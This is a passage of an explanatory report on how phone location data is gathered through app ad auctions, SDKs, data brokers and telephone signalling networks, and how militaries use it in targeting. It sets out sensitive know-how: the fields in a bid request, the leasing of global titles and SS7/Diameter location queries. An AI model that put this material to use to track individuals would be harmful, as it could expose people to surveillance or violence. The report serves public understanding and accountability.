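# Commercial Location Data in AI-Assisted Military Targeting

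## Location data, data brokers and military targeting: the basics

In April 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East and Central Asia, told Congress it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or surveil its personnel. Companies collect this data from ordinary phones and sell it to customers that include the US armed forces.

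Apps and service providers collect location data from phones and sell it to data brokers, who collate it and resell it, sometimes through several intermediaries (Satter, 2026, *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*). A data broker is a company that collects or buys personal data and sells it to others. Thousands of brokers exist, according to Sherman (2026) in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, and they sell data ranging from people's debts and prescriptions to the live positions of their phones. The US government calls data that anyone can buy, including governments, "commercially available information".

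The basic unit of the location data trade is a record that gives a device identifier, a place and a time. A single record is of little use because it shows only that some phone was in one place at one moment, but brokers sell records in bulk. In 2024 a US broker gave journalists a free sample of 3 billion data points from 11 million devices, according to a letter that Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and other members of Congress sent to the Pentagon. That is about 270 points per device on average, which for many phones would be enough to show where they are kept overnight.

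A phone's location points are usually tied together by its advertising ID, a number that Apple's iOS or Google's Android assigns to the device so that advertisers can recognise it across apps. In a later letter, Wyden and Harrigan (2026), a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman, describe the ID as the main link between data from advertising auctions and data from the ready-made code that apps borrow from other companies. A broker can use it to combine both in one lasting profile. The ID contains no name, and users can switch it off. The US Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command now do so on the phones they issue, although Wyden and Harrigan say brokers may still be able to recognise a phone by its other data.

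Telephone companies hold location data from a different source. To deliver calls and messages, a phone network needs to know roughly where the phone is, and when the phone is abroad, its home operator has to get this information from a foreign operator. Operators share it through a system called the signalling network. Locating a phone this way requires no app or satellite positioning, so it works for a cheap handset as well as a smartphone, and switching off the advertising ID does not affect it.

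### Three routes to a phone's location

A state can locate a phone by buying location data, querying the telephone networks, or taking the data through interception, hacking or legal compulsion.

Buying location data requires little besides money. The buyer does not need access to the phone or the network, and the US government holds that it needs no warrant, even for data about Americans. That position rests on a narrow reading of *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court required a warrant before the government could compel a phone company to hand over seven days of location history. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that agencies take the ruling to cover compulsion but not purchase. Foreign governments can also buy the data. Sherman calls many brokers' checks on their customers "horrendously weak", and a hostile government can buy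 through a front company where an open purchase would fail.

Anyone who can send messages on the phone signalling network can query an operator for a given phone's location, using the same form of request that another operator would use to deliver a call. The answer gives one phone's current location, whereas a broker's file typically covers a great many phones over past weeks or months. Some companies sell such queries as a service, but the phone's own operator has not put the data up for sale and may not know that the query was made on behalf of a government.

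Interception ranges from worldwide collection to locating a single phone. In December 2013 the Washington Post reported (in a passage reproduced by the digital rights group EFF) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was gathering nearly 5 billion records a day on the whereabouts of phones around the world. *NSA tracks billions of cellphones daily* (Dozier, 2013) reports that the agency did this by tapping the cables that connect mobile networks. It gives the figure as 5 billion phones, but the Post counted records, and one phone can produce many in a day. The Intercept (2014) described American drones carrying a device that imitates a cell tower. Phones below connect to it without their owners' knowledge, and the military can then locate a phone to within about 30 feet. Hacking means breaking into the phone itself or into an operator's systems. A state can also order an operator on its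 own territory to hand over its records, as the police did in *Carpenter*.

It matters which of these routes a state used, because they differ in who else can use them and which laws apply. Outsiders often don't know. An official who says that a commander was located through a phone could be referring to an app, a mobile operator's records or spyware on the handset. Unless other evidence shows which it was, the accurate entry for the source of the data is "unknown".

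### How a military chooses a target

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface within the first quarter of the next century. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts how the remark became an unofficial slogan and later acquired two more verbs. The sequence, which soldiers also call the kill chain, now organises American doctrine. The two manuals that set it out are the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. In outline:

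1. Find. Sensors or analysts detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix. Analysts confirm what it is and establish its position precisely enough for an attack. Positive identification happens here.
3. Track. Sensors keep it under observation. If they lose it, the staff have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.
4. Select (the manuals' own word is "target"). The staff decide what effect they want and choose a weapon. They check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the list of places that forces must not strike, estimate the harm to civilians, and obtain approval.
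5. Strike (in the manuals, "engage"). The staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon.
6. Assess. Analysts work out whether the strike had the intended effect and may recommend another.

The steps can overlap, and a single armed drone can carry out most of them. The time they take can vary widely. Detailed planning for an air attack generally starts 72 hours ahead, but staff may have only minutes when a target turns up unexpectedly during the day's operations.

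Phone location data can help at several of these points. At the find step, it can expose a site. In 2016 a contractor demonstrated this to senior officers of the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the most sensitive American raids. According to the Wyden letter, he used commercial records to follow phones from the home bases of US special operations units to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for American and allied forces at the time. Anyone with the same data could have used this method to find the factory, without satellites or spies.

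Confirming that someone is present belongs to the fix step. The Air Force manual describes a building that forces watch but that becomes a target only when a particular person, group or piece of equipment arrives. The appearance of that person's known phone at the address is an obvious trigger for treating the building as a target, but it confirms only that the phone has arrived. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define positive identification as based on observation and analysis of the target's characteristics, and their first example is visual recognition. A phone's location is a poor substitute for that.

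The Air Force manual lists the "habits, movement patterns" of enemy leaders among the things that planners need to know. Analysts use many records to work out a person's or group's regular movements and contacts, which they call a pattern of life. Planners can use this to predict where someone will probably be tomorrow, which may be more useful than knowing where he was an hour ago. Stored records also let analysts trace a target's past movements, which live surveillance can't do. The manual describes running the track step in reverse, in which analysts who have confirmed that a target is genuine go through recorded sensor data to follow it back to its point of origin, such as a base camp. A drone's recording begins only when the drone arrives, while a broker's file may go back months before anyone took an interest in the phone.

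The German case shows how much of this a buyer can see. In the free sample from 2024, the journalists found 12,313 devices whose records placed them in or around at least 11 military sites in Germany, and they used the data to follow American personnel off base. Large bases are publicly known, but the records also showed when individual devices came and went and where their owners went afterwards.

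The last use of location data is at the select step, where staff estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a collateral damage estimate for each weapon under consideration, and the commander uses it to judge whether the expected harm is proportionate. Phones can serve as a proxy for people in this estimate, but a poor one. Small children do not carry them, some adults carry two, and in a bombed city phone batteries run down and cell towers fail. If staff assume that people have left when their phones stop transmitting, the estimate will be too low in the places where civilians are worst off.

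### Chosen or confirmed, site or person

Location data can be the reason a target is on a target list, or a check on a target that analysts picked for other reasons. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the target would have been listed without the data.

A former JSOC drone operator, speaking anonymously to The Intercept, gave the clearest account of the difference. He estimated that almost 90 percent of the strikes and night raids he worked on in Afghanistan were "triggered by SIGINT", meaning signals intelligence from a unit that tracked phones. In Yemen, where JSOC had almost no informants, he said that operators found targets by their phone signals and then fixed their position with the drone's camera. The camera could confirm that a man was travelling with the phone, but it was much less able to confirm that he was the intended target.

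A spokesperson for the White House's National Security Council disputed this account, telling The Intercept that "our assessments are not based on a single piece of information". The operator agreed that a strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, but complained that both often relied on the NSA. If two pieces of intelligence depend on the same phone, they share its errors, so counting them separately makes the intelligence seem more reliable than it is.

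The distinction matters most when the data is wrong. If location data was used to choose the target, a mistaken link between a phone and a person puts the wrong person on the list, and later steps may only track that person accurately. If the data was used only to confirm the presence of someone already identified by other means, a mistake is more likely to send the weapon to the wrong place or at the wrong time. That can kill just as many people, but investigators would look for the fault in a different part of the targeting process.

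It also matters whether the target is a fixed site or a moving person. A headquarters will probably be in the same place next month, so records that are weeks old can still help find it. When hundreds of phones gather at the same gate, no single record has to be right. Hitting a person requires fresh data and depends on one device, which someone else may be carrying. The former operator said some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to them. Some Taliban leaders had their men throw their SIM cards into a bag at meetings and draw new ones at random, while other targets, unaware of the tracking, lent their phones to relatives.

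Bulk records from a broker are therefore better suited to sites and routines than to a person on the move, unless the seller can deliver them almost live. The watched building in the Air Force manual is a mixed case because old data is enough for the building, but the decision to strike it depends on one person's arrival. The manual also warns against assuming that planners always pick fixed sites in advance, since a building can become urgent within an hour and planners can schedule an attack on a vehicle days ahead.

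### From intercepted metadata to bought data

American forces were targeting people through their phones long before the press reported that they bought phone data. The NSA had increasingly used real-time phone tracking against individuals abroad since 2001, and the unit responsible, Geo Cell, had the motto "We Track 'Em, You Whack 'Em", according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Daily Beast's *NSA Tracks Cellphones for Drone Targeting* (2013).

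The best-known sentence about the practice comes from Michael Hayden, who had led first the NSA and then the CIA. At a debate at Johns Hopkins University in April 2014, he agreed with the claim that metadata can reveal everything about a person and added, "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata is information about a communication other than its content, such as who called whom, when and from where. Writers often leave out Hayden's next sentence, which ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) gives in full: "But that's not what we do with this metadata." By "this metadata" he apparently meant the records of Americans' calls that the NSA obtained from telephone companies. The remark is good evidence that the United States used phone metadata to kill people abroad, but it isn't evidence about bought data, because the tracking that The Intercept and the Post described relied on interception.

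The commercial alternative existed by 2016, when the contractor gave his demonstration, but the public learned of the demonstration only in 2021. The first press reports of government purchases came in 2020. In February, *Federal Agencies Use Cellphone Location Data for Immigration Enforcement* (Tau and Hackman, 2020) revealed that the Trump administration had bought access to a database of the movements of millions of phones in America. The data came from ordinary apps for games, weather and shopping whose users had allowed them to log the phone's location. In November, *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps* (Cox, 2020) reported that the armed forces were also customers. The most popular app it linked to the trade was a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. A passage in *The US Military Buys Commercial Location Data* (Schneier, 2020) describes a US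 Special Operations Command contract as part of the first evidence that such purchases had spread from law enforcement to the military. None of these reports connected the data to a particular strike.

The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. That day the head of Central Command put the whole region on its highest level of force protection, which imposed the tightest limits on location features in soldiers' phones. By late June, when Sherman wrote, the two sides had reached a ceasefire. Central Command's reports concerned the use of commercial data against American troops, but the US military also uses such data. The Maven Smart System, software it used to identify possible targets in Iran, draws on data brokers as well as satellites, drones and social media, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026).

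## How apps and advertising auctions produce location records for sale

The location records that brokers sell come from ordinary apps and leave the phone by two main routes. One is the advertising auction, in which data about the user goes to companies that might want to show them an ad. The other is the software development kit (SDK), ready-made code from another company that developers include in their apps. In an internal privacy assessment, the US border agency listed both as sources of the location data it was buying (CBP, 2022).

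### The auction

When someone opens a free weather app that has space for an ad, an automatic auction called real-time bidding determines whose ad will fill it. As EFF (2026) describes it, the app contacts an advertising technology company, which puts the information it has about the user into a message called a bid request and sends it to potential advertisers. Their software compares the request with existing profiles to determine whether to bid. The highest bidder's ad appears within a fraction of a second of the app's first contact with the company.

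The man's bid request might contain the following fields. The values are fictional.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| App | Free weather app | Where the ad will appear |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 08:12:31 | When the app requested an ad |
| Advertising ID | 3f1b7a52-90c4-4e1d-b6a8-52d07e9c41f3 | The same in every app on the phone |
| IP address | 203.0.113.47 | The phone's internet address, a rough guide to its area |
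| Device | Android phone, set to German | Helps to tell phones apart |
| Latitude, longitude | 48.20849, 16.37208 | A point in central Vienna |
| Location source | 1 | The phone's own location services |
| Accuracy | 12 metres | The phone's estimate of its error |
| Age of location | 40 seconds | Time since the phone last worked out its position |
| Interests | Skiing, car loans | For choosing an ad |

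*Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) reports that most of this process follows OpenRTB, a standard maintained by the technology arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body. Docs.rs' *openrtb2 0.3.0*, a reference for programmers, lists the standard's location fields. Some of them also appear in *Open RTB API integration*, the ad exchange Equativ's instructions for companies that send it bid requests. A request contains precise coordinates only if the user has let the app use the phone's location.

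One company wins the space, but every company that received the request now has a location record for the man's phone. Bidders receive the data so that they can decide what the space is worth to them. Estimates of how many companies receive each request differ widely. Technologists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write of potentially dozens of bidders. *Uncovering Webloc* (Christl, Perry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, gives dozens or hundreds, and EFF gives thousands. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024) cites an estimate that the auctions broadcast the average American internet user's activity 747 times a day.

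Many of these broadcasts contain no precise position. According to Google's *Geographical Targeting*, the company's bid requests give only a coarse location based on the internet address, never on GPS, with coordinates no finer than 0.01 degrees, or roughly a kilometre. If this is accurate, the precise coordinates in brokers' files come from other exchanges or from SDKs.

### What Mobilewalla kept

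The exchanges that run the auctions generally forbid bidders to use the data for anything except advertising, but the FTC technologists note that few if any technical controls enforce the rule. The best-documented case is Mobilewalla, a data broker in the US state of Georgia. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* alleges that the company bid for advertising space on behalf of clients and kept the data from the bid requests even when it lost. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60 percent of its consumer data came from auctions between January 2018 and June 2020. It bought the rest from other brokers and aggregators. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, but many of the figures are its own.

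EFF says Mobilewalla collected data on over a billion people, while the FTC counted more than 2 billion advertising IDs for the period. IDs outnumber people because a user can reset the ID and may own several devices. Most of these IDs had no location attached. Mobilewalla collected IDs with locations for about 77 million devices in 2018, 273 million in 2019 and 269 million in 2020, and the FTC put the total at more than 500 million when it announced the settlement. For the other IDs, the company had details such as the name of the app, which it used to fill out its profiles.

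The FTC also alleged that Mobilewalla passed on location data for government purposes. In one case, a client supplied a list of advertising IDs, and the company returned thousands of coordinates from its database showing where the devices had been. It also provided the times and the names of the apps that had produced the records, including two gay dating apps.

### Code inside the app

A software development kit (SDK) collects data from inside an app. Developers include SDKs to add a function, get statistics about their users or earn advertising income, and some brokers pay developers to include theirs. iPhone and Android users normally don't see this code. According to an August 2026 EFF investigation, Android has no separate location permission for SDKs, so a user who gives an app access to the phone's location also gives that access to every SDK in the app.

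Data from SDKs usually covers fewer people than data from auctions. Christl and colleagues mention a company that sold to the US military through another firm and claimed to collect data from 40 million phones through its SDK in 400 apps. A broker that used auction data claimed to cover more than a billion devices. The two sources also provide different details. Bid requests can include a person's age, gender, interests and purchases, because advertisers want this information. An SDK may be able to read everything its host app can, including nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices and the sensor that measures how someone is holding the phone.

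The more important difference for following a phone is in timing and precision. An auction produces a record only when an app requests an ad, and some exchanges blur the position or leave it out. An SDK can take the position directly from the phone, sometimes in the background. It may not need GPS, because a phone that picks up a particular Wi-Fi router must be close to it, and a company with a map of routers can work out where the phone is. *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025) examined 52 SDKs that use wireless signals in this way, across 9,976 Android apps.

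Many brokers have moved from SDKs to auctions, according to 404 Media's *Candy Crush, Tinder, MyFitnessPal*. A broker using SDKs needs a deal with each app's developer, whereas a bidder in an auction can receive data from thousands of apps without contacting their developers. The two routes overlap, because the code that requests an ad is often itself an SDK. That SDK reads the phone's location and puts it into the bid request, and a broker taking part in the auction collects the location from there.

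### From aggregator to government

The FTC also settled with Gravy Analytics, a broker in Virginia, and its subsidiary Venntel. The *Complaint* alleged that Gravy bought all its location data from suppliers, some of which had bought it from other suppliers. EFF says Mobilewalla was one of Gravy's suppliers. Gravy sold data to businesses and passed it to Venntel, which sold it to the public sector, including government contractors. The Record reported that Venntel's data also powers Locate X, a phone-tracking product from the contractor Babel Street. A position from the weather app in Vienna could thus pass through an ad exchange, Mobilewalla, Gravy, Venntel and a contractor before an official saw it.

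Information about a location record's origin can be lost at each step. A company that takes data from an auction may know the app's name but has no dealings with its developer. An aggregator mixes records from many suppliers and removes duplicates. Venntel, CBP's supplier, replaced the advertising ID with its own identifier. In the standard version of the software, CBP's staff could see only this identifier, the locations and the times, which don't show whether a position came from GPS or an internet address. An enhanced version restored the advertising ID and other details about the device, and Venntel sold a tool for converting its identifiers back, so customers who pay can recover some of the history.

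Losing track of a record's origin matters when an analyst wants a second source. CBP got data from one supplier's platform and from two other commercial platforms that drew on the same data. An analyst who found a phone at the same address on all three might think that three sources agreed, when all three could be showing the same record. Buyers can also be wrong about the country of origin. Sherman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* that a US broker supplied the free sample that exposed phones at German bases, but a Lithuanian broker had reportedly gathered it.

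Brokers did little to check what users had agreed to. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla typically checked the privacy notices of three to five apps per supplier, once, although some suppliers collected data from thousands of apps. Gravy kept buying from suppliers that refused to show it their notices. One supplier sent a sample consent screen that began "Let's get you some cash" and asked users to share their location to see nearby shops and offers. It did not mention brokers or governments. Another supplier told Gravy that its users had agreed to share data with named companies. Gravy knew it was not one of them but used the data anyway and gave it to Venntel.

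In January 2025 a hacker published some of Gravy's files, which listed thousands of iPhone and Android apps, including Candy Crush, Tinder, pregnancy trackers and prayer apps. A security analyst who reviewed some of the data for 404 Media said it seemed to be the first public proof that one of the largest brokers selling to governments was getting data from advertising auctions. Several developers said they had never heard of Gravy, according to EFF. That would be expected if the data came from auctions, so an app's presence in the files is weak evidence that its developer sold data. Kaspersky's *Geolocation data brokers* describes a fragment of the leak containing about 30 million records from sources that included 3,455 Android apps. The hacker claimed to have 10 terabytes, which would be more than 200 billion records at the same density.

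### How accurate the records are

A record's accuracy depends first on how the phone or the broker worked out the position. An Android app with permission for precise location usually gets a position to within about 50 metres, and sometimes to within 3, according to EFF. Permission for approximate location gives an area of about 3 square kilometres. A broker that has only the IP address can usually guess no more than the city. *Living in a pandemic* (2021) used records from one company's SDK and found that their stated accuracy clustered around 5 metres and 65 metres, with some worse than 100. A record accurate to 5 metres can show which building a phone was in, but one accurate to 65 metres may place the phone in the wrong building or on the wrong side of a perimeter fence.

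Brokers' descriptions can make location data sound more accurate than it is. Gravy told customers that its coordinates should have at least five decimal places, and the FTC took this to mean precision of about one metre, enough to identify the room a person was in. Five decimal places specify a point to about a metre, but they don't show that the phone was there, because software can write an estimate to five decimal places even when it is off by 65 metres.

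A similar confusion can produce false coordinates. When Google knows only the city, it gives the coordinates of the city's centre and a radius that shows how imprecise the location is. If a company further down the chain drops the radius, everyone Google could place only in that city will appear to be at the same spot. HexDocs' *OpenRtbEcto.V2.BidRequest.Geo*, another programmers' reference for the OpenRTB standard, advises against sending such centre points as coordinates. Tall buildings also interfere with GPS, which can make a phone seem to jump between streets. Some data is fraudulent, too. Bid requests with locations attract higher bids, so dishonest sellers have a reason to invent locations. CBP's supplier said it filtered out duplicate, inaccurate and fraudulent records, but the released document does not show how well this worked.

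Most phones also leave long gaps in their location records. *Location-Based Service (LBS) Data Quality Metrics and Effects on Mobility Inference* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined one company's records for the Boston area in January and February 2020. It measured the completeness of about 25 million device-days, each consisting of one device's records for one day. Only about 1.1 percent came close to continuous tracking, defined as at least 300 records spread over 40 or more of the day's 48 half-hour periods, with no gap longer than 40 minutes. About 31 percent passed the loosest test, which required only 20 records spread over at least ten of those periods and allowed gaps of up to eight hours. The number of devices equaled about 9 percent of the area's population. Because of the gaps and limited coverage, a person's absence from such data is very weak evidence that they were somewhere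 else.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because users switch location off, operating systems limit what apps can do in the background, and a phone may send its stored positions only now and then. CBP wrote that its data came only from devices in use. Coverage also varies from place to place. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026) compared two sources of phone data and found that each represented different parts of the country badly. In the source that combined many apps, the bias was worse where fewer people had internet access and incomes were lower. A military that counted civilians with such data would probably make its largest errors in poor areas.

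### Delay

A location record can be out of date before it leaves the phone, because phones store their last position and may reuse it. A bid request sent at 08:12 may give the phone's position at 07:30. The OpenRTB standard has a field for the age of the position, but a buyer who receives only an identifier, a place and a time can't correct for the delay.

Bidders receive location data almost immediately, while the ad is loading, but resale takes longer. Gravy offered its business customers data from as recently as the previous 48 hours, with daily and weekly delivery among the options, and CBP wrote that its supplier offered no real-time tracking. Venntel advertised auction data as a source of "real-time" locations and sold a tool to "continuously" track a single device, although the tool could show only the data Venntel had received. The fragment that Kaspersky described came mostly from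 the first days of January 2025, and the hack became public the same month, so Gravy had the records within weeks at most and perhaps within hours. A government that buys through a long chain of resellers will usually get older data. A government that bids in the auctions itself, or hires a company that does, can get a phone's position almost live, but only when the phone is loading an ad.

### Why flawed data can still expose someone

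Christl and colleagues argue that even if 90 percent of the data is wrong, it can still be used to watch a particular person, as long as it includes that person's device. This is largely right as a warning to people who want to stay hidden. Suppose a broker has 200 records of an officer's phone from one month and 180 of them are wrong. If the 20 correct records place the phone at the same house on a dozen nights, and the wrong ones are scattered around the city, the house will stand out.

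The argument does not apply to a decision to attack, because an analyst who wants to know whether the officer is at home tonight has to rely on the latest record, which in this example has a nine in ten chance of being wrong. More data does not always help, because some errors repeat. A false position at the centre of a city may appear every day and look like a habit. A file can therefore put a person in danger even when it is too inaccurate to justify a strike on his recorded location.

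### What Apple and Google changed

Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users before tracking their phones by advertising ID. When Apple introduced the prompt, 96 percent of US users refused, according to EFF. Without the ID, brokers lose their easiest way to join records from different apps. Christl and colleagues write that Apple's change reduced access to location data much more than Google's tighter Android permissions did. Collectors responded by concentrating on apps that need a location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps.

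A user who refuses tracking through Apple's prompt can still let the app use their location. *Uncovering Relationships between Android Developers, User Privacy, and Developer Willingness* (2026) points out that fingerprinting, which recognises a phone by its other characteristics, also gets around such controls. The Gravy files, from more than three years after Apple's change, still included iPhone apps.

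On Android, the advertising ID is still on unless the user removes it. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) recorded the internet traffic of Android apps that use the advertising industry's standard system for managing consent. Many of the apps sent the ID without consent, games more often than any other type. In one stage of the tests, 238 developers had only apps that sent the ID without consent and 131 had none that did, which suggests the practice depends largely on how a developer builds its apps.

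EFF's August 2026 investigation found that apps also often share location by default. It identified four advertising SDKs, from InMobi, BidMachine, Verve and Huawei, that collect the user's location by default once an Android app has permission, according to their documentation. InMobi told developers that "location-enriched impressions typically yield higher revenue". Verve replied that its SDK blurs the position first, and its published code confirmed this. BidMachine had said that it did not collect precise locations, but when EFF recorded the traffic of two apps, QR Scanner and GPS Speedometer, both were sending the company precise coordinates. BidMachine then corrected its documentation but left the default unchanged. Google's app store shows more than 50 million downloads for QR Scanner and 10 million for GPS Speedometer. A speedometer app can't work without the phone's location, and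 GPS Speedometer's users had no way to share it with the app but not with BidMachine.

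## How access to telephone networks is sold and used to locate phones

The telephone network has a phone's location even if the owner denies it to every app. Operators share these locations with one another over a signalling network. Surveillance companies have found ways to query operators over that network, and they sell the locations they get, mostly to governments.

### Why operators reveal where a phone is

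A mobile network divides its territory into cells, each with its own base station. Suppose a Canadian takes her phone to New Zealand. The local network keeps track of which cells she is near, because otherwise it would have to search the whole country for her phone whenever someone called. But her callers dial a Canadian number, so each call goes first to her operator in Canada, which has to ask the New Zealand network how to reach her. Citizen Lab's *Finding You* (2023) reproduces a captured query about a Toronto phone. The reply identified the New Zealand cell the phone was using.

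Such a reply normally contains a code for the country, network, area and cell, but no coordinates. Whoever sent the query then looks up the cell in a database of base stations. Some of these databases are public, as Lighthouse Reports' *From telecom protocols to a 1.5 million row dataset* explains. Precision depends on how close together the base stations are. *Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026), another Citizen Lab report, puts it at anything from a kilometre in cities to a hundred kilometres in the countryside. Some types of query can instead return coordinates from satellite positioning.

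On 2G and 3G networks, these messages follow a set of rules called SS7, which dates from the 1970s. Engineers designed it for a small group of telephone companies that trusted one another. It has no way to verify who sent a message or whether someone altered it on the way. The receiving network replies to whatever return address the message carries.

Operators can't refuse all location queries, because some are legitimate. A signalling firewall can allow the Canadian operator to ask about its own customer and block a Cambodian operator that has no good reason to ask. But it has to pick out a few improper queries among millions of proper ones, and an operator that blocks too much cuts off its own customers. A British government source quoted in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Spy companies using Channel Islands to track phones around the world* (2020) said that if you get it wrong,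 "you disconnect yourself from the rest of the world". Citizen Lab cites an industry estimate that only about a quarter of operators worldwide had such a firewall at the end of 2021.

A firewall also gives little protection against the phone's own operator. Between October and December 2019, Saudi Arabia's three largest operators sent one American network nearly 8 million location queries about the 47,556 Saudi phones roaming on it. On one day that Citizen Lab examined, the operators located each phone about every 11 minutes. The queries got through because the operators were asking about their own customers. Citizen Lab concludes that the Saudi state was probably behind the queries, which would mean it tracked its residents in the United States without buying data.

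Diameter, the newer set of rules for 4G and most 5G roaming, supports two protections that SS7 lacks, encryption and a way for networks to verify one another. Miller and Lange write that operators have largely failed to put them in place and still rely on mutual trust. They blame business practices that put availability and revenue ahead of security, not faults in the software. An operator that insisted on verification would also risk losing its connection to every partner that had not set it up.

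An operator that protects only its 4G connections still leaves its 4G customers exposed through 3G. A roaming phone can register on both networks at the same time so that it can fall back on one when the other is unavailable. Someone who fails to get the phone's location through one network can then try the other.

### The market in access

Mobile operators sell access to the private exchange that carries signalling messages between countries, though only operators are supposed to have it. Each operator has a block of numbers that serve as addresses for its equipment. On SS7, such an address is called a global title. It looks like a phone number and identifies the sender of a message. Operators can lease out global titles they don't need, and the lessee's queries then appear to come from the operator. A lessee can also sublease, which puts another company between the operator and whoever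 sends the queries. Citizen Lab gives the usual price of a lease as $5,000 to $15,000 a month.

Many lessees have ordinary uses for a global title, such as delivering text messages or running a small mobile brand. Companies that already have a connection also sell services over it, so a customer may not need a lease. Number-lookup services, for instance, charge to check whether a phone is active and which network it is on. A tracker needs this information before asking which cell the phone is in.

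Small operators have the most to gain from leasing. "If it's a small island you're probably going to get access," an industry executive told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Jersey and Guernsey, in the Channel Islands, are especially attractive because they share Britain's +44 country code, which foreign networks tend to trust, and because British regulators have almost no power over their operators. The GSMA, the operators' trade association, has advised against leasing since 2023, but its code of conduct still has no meaningful signatories, according to Commsrisk's *Investigation Shows Telcos in Israel, UK and Jersey Enable Spying on Phones*. Ofcom, the British regulator, banned leasing in April 2025, after its *Global titles and mobile network security* found that the industry's own measures had failed.

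Surveillance vendors combine an address and a connection with software that locates a phone from its number. Andreas Fink, a telecoms entrepreneur, ran one such business from a house in Basel. Lighthouse Reports' *Ghost in the network*, a 2023 investigation by a group of journalists, linked more than 100 global titles to him and his company, Fink Telecom Services. He made his system available to governments and companies, and demonstrated it to intelligence officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by locating a man they said ran an anonymous Facebook account critical of the government. His company also carried ordinary messages. Lighthouse Reports' *Two Factor Insecurity* found that login codes from over 1,000 companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, passed through it. An operator that blocked all of Fink's traffic might therefore have stopped its customers from logging in to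 their accounts.

One trace from Guerrero, Mexico, shows that someone tried to get data, including the location, from a journalist's phone the day before the journalist was murdered. The attempt was traced to a global title that Fink had leased. He says he was not using it at the time, which is hard to disprove because subleases are common in this market.

Fink's customers included Rayzone Group, an Israeli company that sells location tracking and interception. Invoices show that a Rayzone subsidiary in the British Virgin Islands also rented a global title from the operator Sure Guernsey for three months from January 2018, at $13,000 a month. On 3 March someone used that global title to query the phone of Hervé Jaubert, captain of the yacht on which Princess Latifa was fleeing her father, the ruler of Dubai. Further queries came through networks in Jersey, Cameroon, Israel, Laos and the United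 States, and commandos stormed the yacht on 4 March.

This is the closest any of these investigations comes to a military operation, and the queries may not have contributed to it. Firewalls stopped the queries from foreign networks, and Jaubert told the Bureau that he didn't have the phone with him. Rayzone denied any part in the operation and said that only its customers, all government authorities, use its location tools. The Bureau also saw data on part of the company's business between August 2019 and April 2020. It shows thousands of signals sent into more than 130 networks, but not whether they worked or how many phones they concerned.

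The evidence on First Wap, a Jakarta company run by European executives, is much fuller because it includes query results. Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets* (October 2025) draws on an archive of 1.5 million records from the company's tracking software, Altamides, covering more than 14,000 phone numbers in over 160 countries. Successful queries returned a position within seconds. Some records have no position because the query failed or because First Wap's database did not contain the phone's cell. Governments usually ran Altamides through an operator in their own country, but First Wap also offered a connection through Liechtenstein's national operator, which carried hundreds of thousands of queries.

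The people tracked included associates of Patrick Karegeya, a Rwandan opposition leader living in South Africa. Someone located his bodyguard in 2012, about 18 months before Karegeya was found strangled in a hotel room. That gap is too long to show that the tracking helped his killers. The archive also includes records of a teacher, a therapist and a woman whose stalker followed her for ten months, so customers other than governments evidently had access, some through resellers. The archive does not show which customer made each query. First Wap denies any illegal activity and says it does no tracking itself. Telecom Liechtenstein said it was unaware of any misuse and suspended its dealings with the company.

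Governments can also hack into telephone networks without using a vendor. Miller and Lange list three hacking groups that have attacked telecoms companies and reportedly have ties to states, including MuddyWater, which belongs to Iran's intelligence ministry. A paid lookup, by contrast, falls somewhere between buying data and intercepting it.

### The "Bad Connection" investigation

In late 2024 Citizen Lab began investigating odd entries in the logs of a signalling firewall. Its report, *Bad Connection*, published in April 2026, was the first to link live tracking attempts to particular operators' signalling equipment. Cellusys, which makes firewalls for operators, supplied much of the data, and three other telecoms companies contributed records. Citizen Lab compared this data with operators' technical filings to the GSMA, internet routing data and regulators' public lists of who holds which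 numbers.

They grouped the attempts by technical patterns that a sender would struggle to hide. Each network's equipment normally numbers its messages independently, but in these logs, queries that supposedly came from different countries had almost consecutive numbers, which suggests that one system produced them all. Other clues were unusual message formats, identical contents and repeated use of the same addresses. Messages using five of the ten SS7 addresses also entered the international network through a different carrier from the one in the operator's filing, a sign that someone other than the operator had sent them.

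This produced two groups, which Miller and Lange call STA1 and STA2, short for "surveillance threat actor".

| | STA1 | STA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack examined most closely | 25 November 2024 | 11 February 2025 |
| Tracking attempts found | Over 500 since November 2022 | Over 15,700 since October 2022 |
| Networks through which Diameter queries appeared to enter | Tango Networks UK, 019Mobile (Israel) | Airtel Jersey |
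| SS7 addresses in the attack | Seatel and Cadcomms (Cambodia), Tmcel (Mozambique), Telenabler (Sweden), TIM (Italy), FL1 (Liechtenstein), Utel (Uganda) | Telenabler, FL1, Airtel Rwanda |
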